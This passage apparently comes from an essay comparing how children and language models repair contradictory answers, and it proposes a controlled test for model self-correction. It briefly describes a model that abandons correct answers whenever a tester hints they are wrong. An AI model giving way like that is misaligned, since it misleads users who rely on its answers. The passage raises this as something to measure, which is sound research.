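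The claim about repair is more promising, because an adult who realises that they have called each of two things bigger than the other will usually laugh and correct themselves. People seem to learn to do this. The children whom Holland and Palermo taught to use "less" showed no concern about their earlier wrong answers. When Wales and colleagues repeated their questions, the younger English-speaking children tended to keep the same answer, while many of the older ones took the repetition as a reason to doubt their answer and changed it. The conservation task shows that changing an answer doesn't always improve it.

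Teachers often try to correct a misconception by having students commit to it and then showing them why it is wrong. Kloos (2010) warns that this may backfire by making the mistaken idea more prominent. She recommends arranging tasks so that people get them right from the start.

The order-swap tests leave the matter open for models, because the researchers never showed a model both of its answers. GPT-4o rejected its own bad rhyme, which suggests that a model can sometimes detect its mistakes when it rereads them. But finding a fault in one line of verse is easier than deciding which of two conflicting answers to give up.

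A fair test would show a model both of its answers about a pair of objects and ask whether both can be true and, if not, which is wrong. It would also need a control in which the two answers are correct and compatible but the tester hints that something is wrong. A model that revises its answers just as readily in the control has only learned to give way when questioned, as a six-year-old may when asked the same question twice. If it leaves the compatible answers alone and corrects the false one in the contradictory pair, it is correcting its own contradiction, which the critic says only people do.
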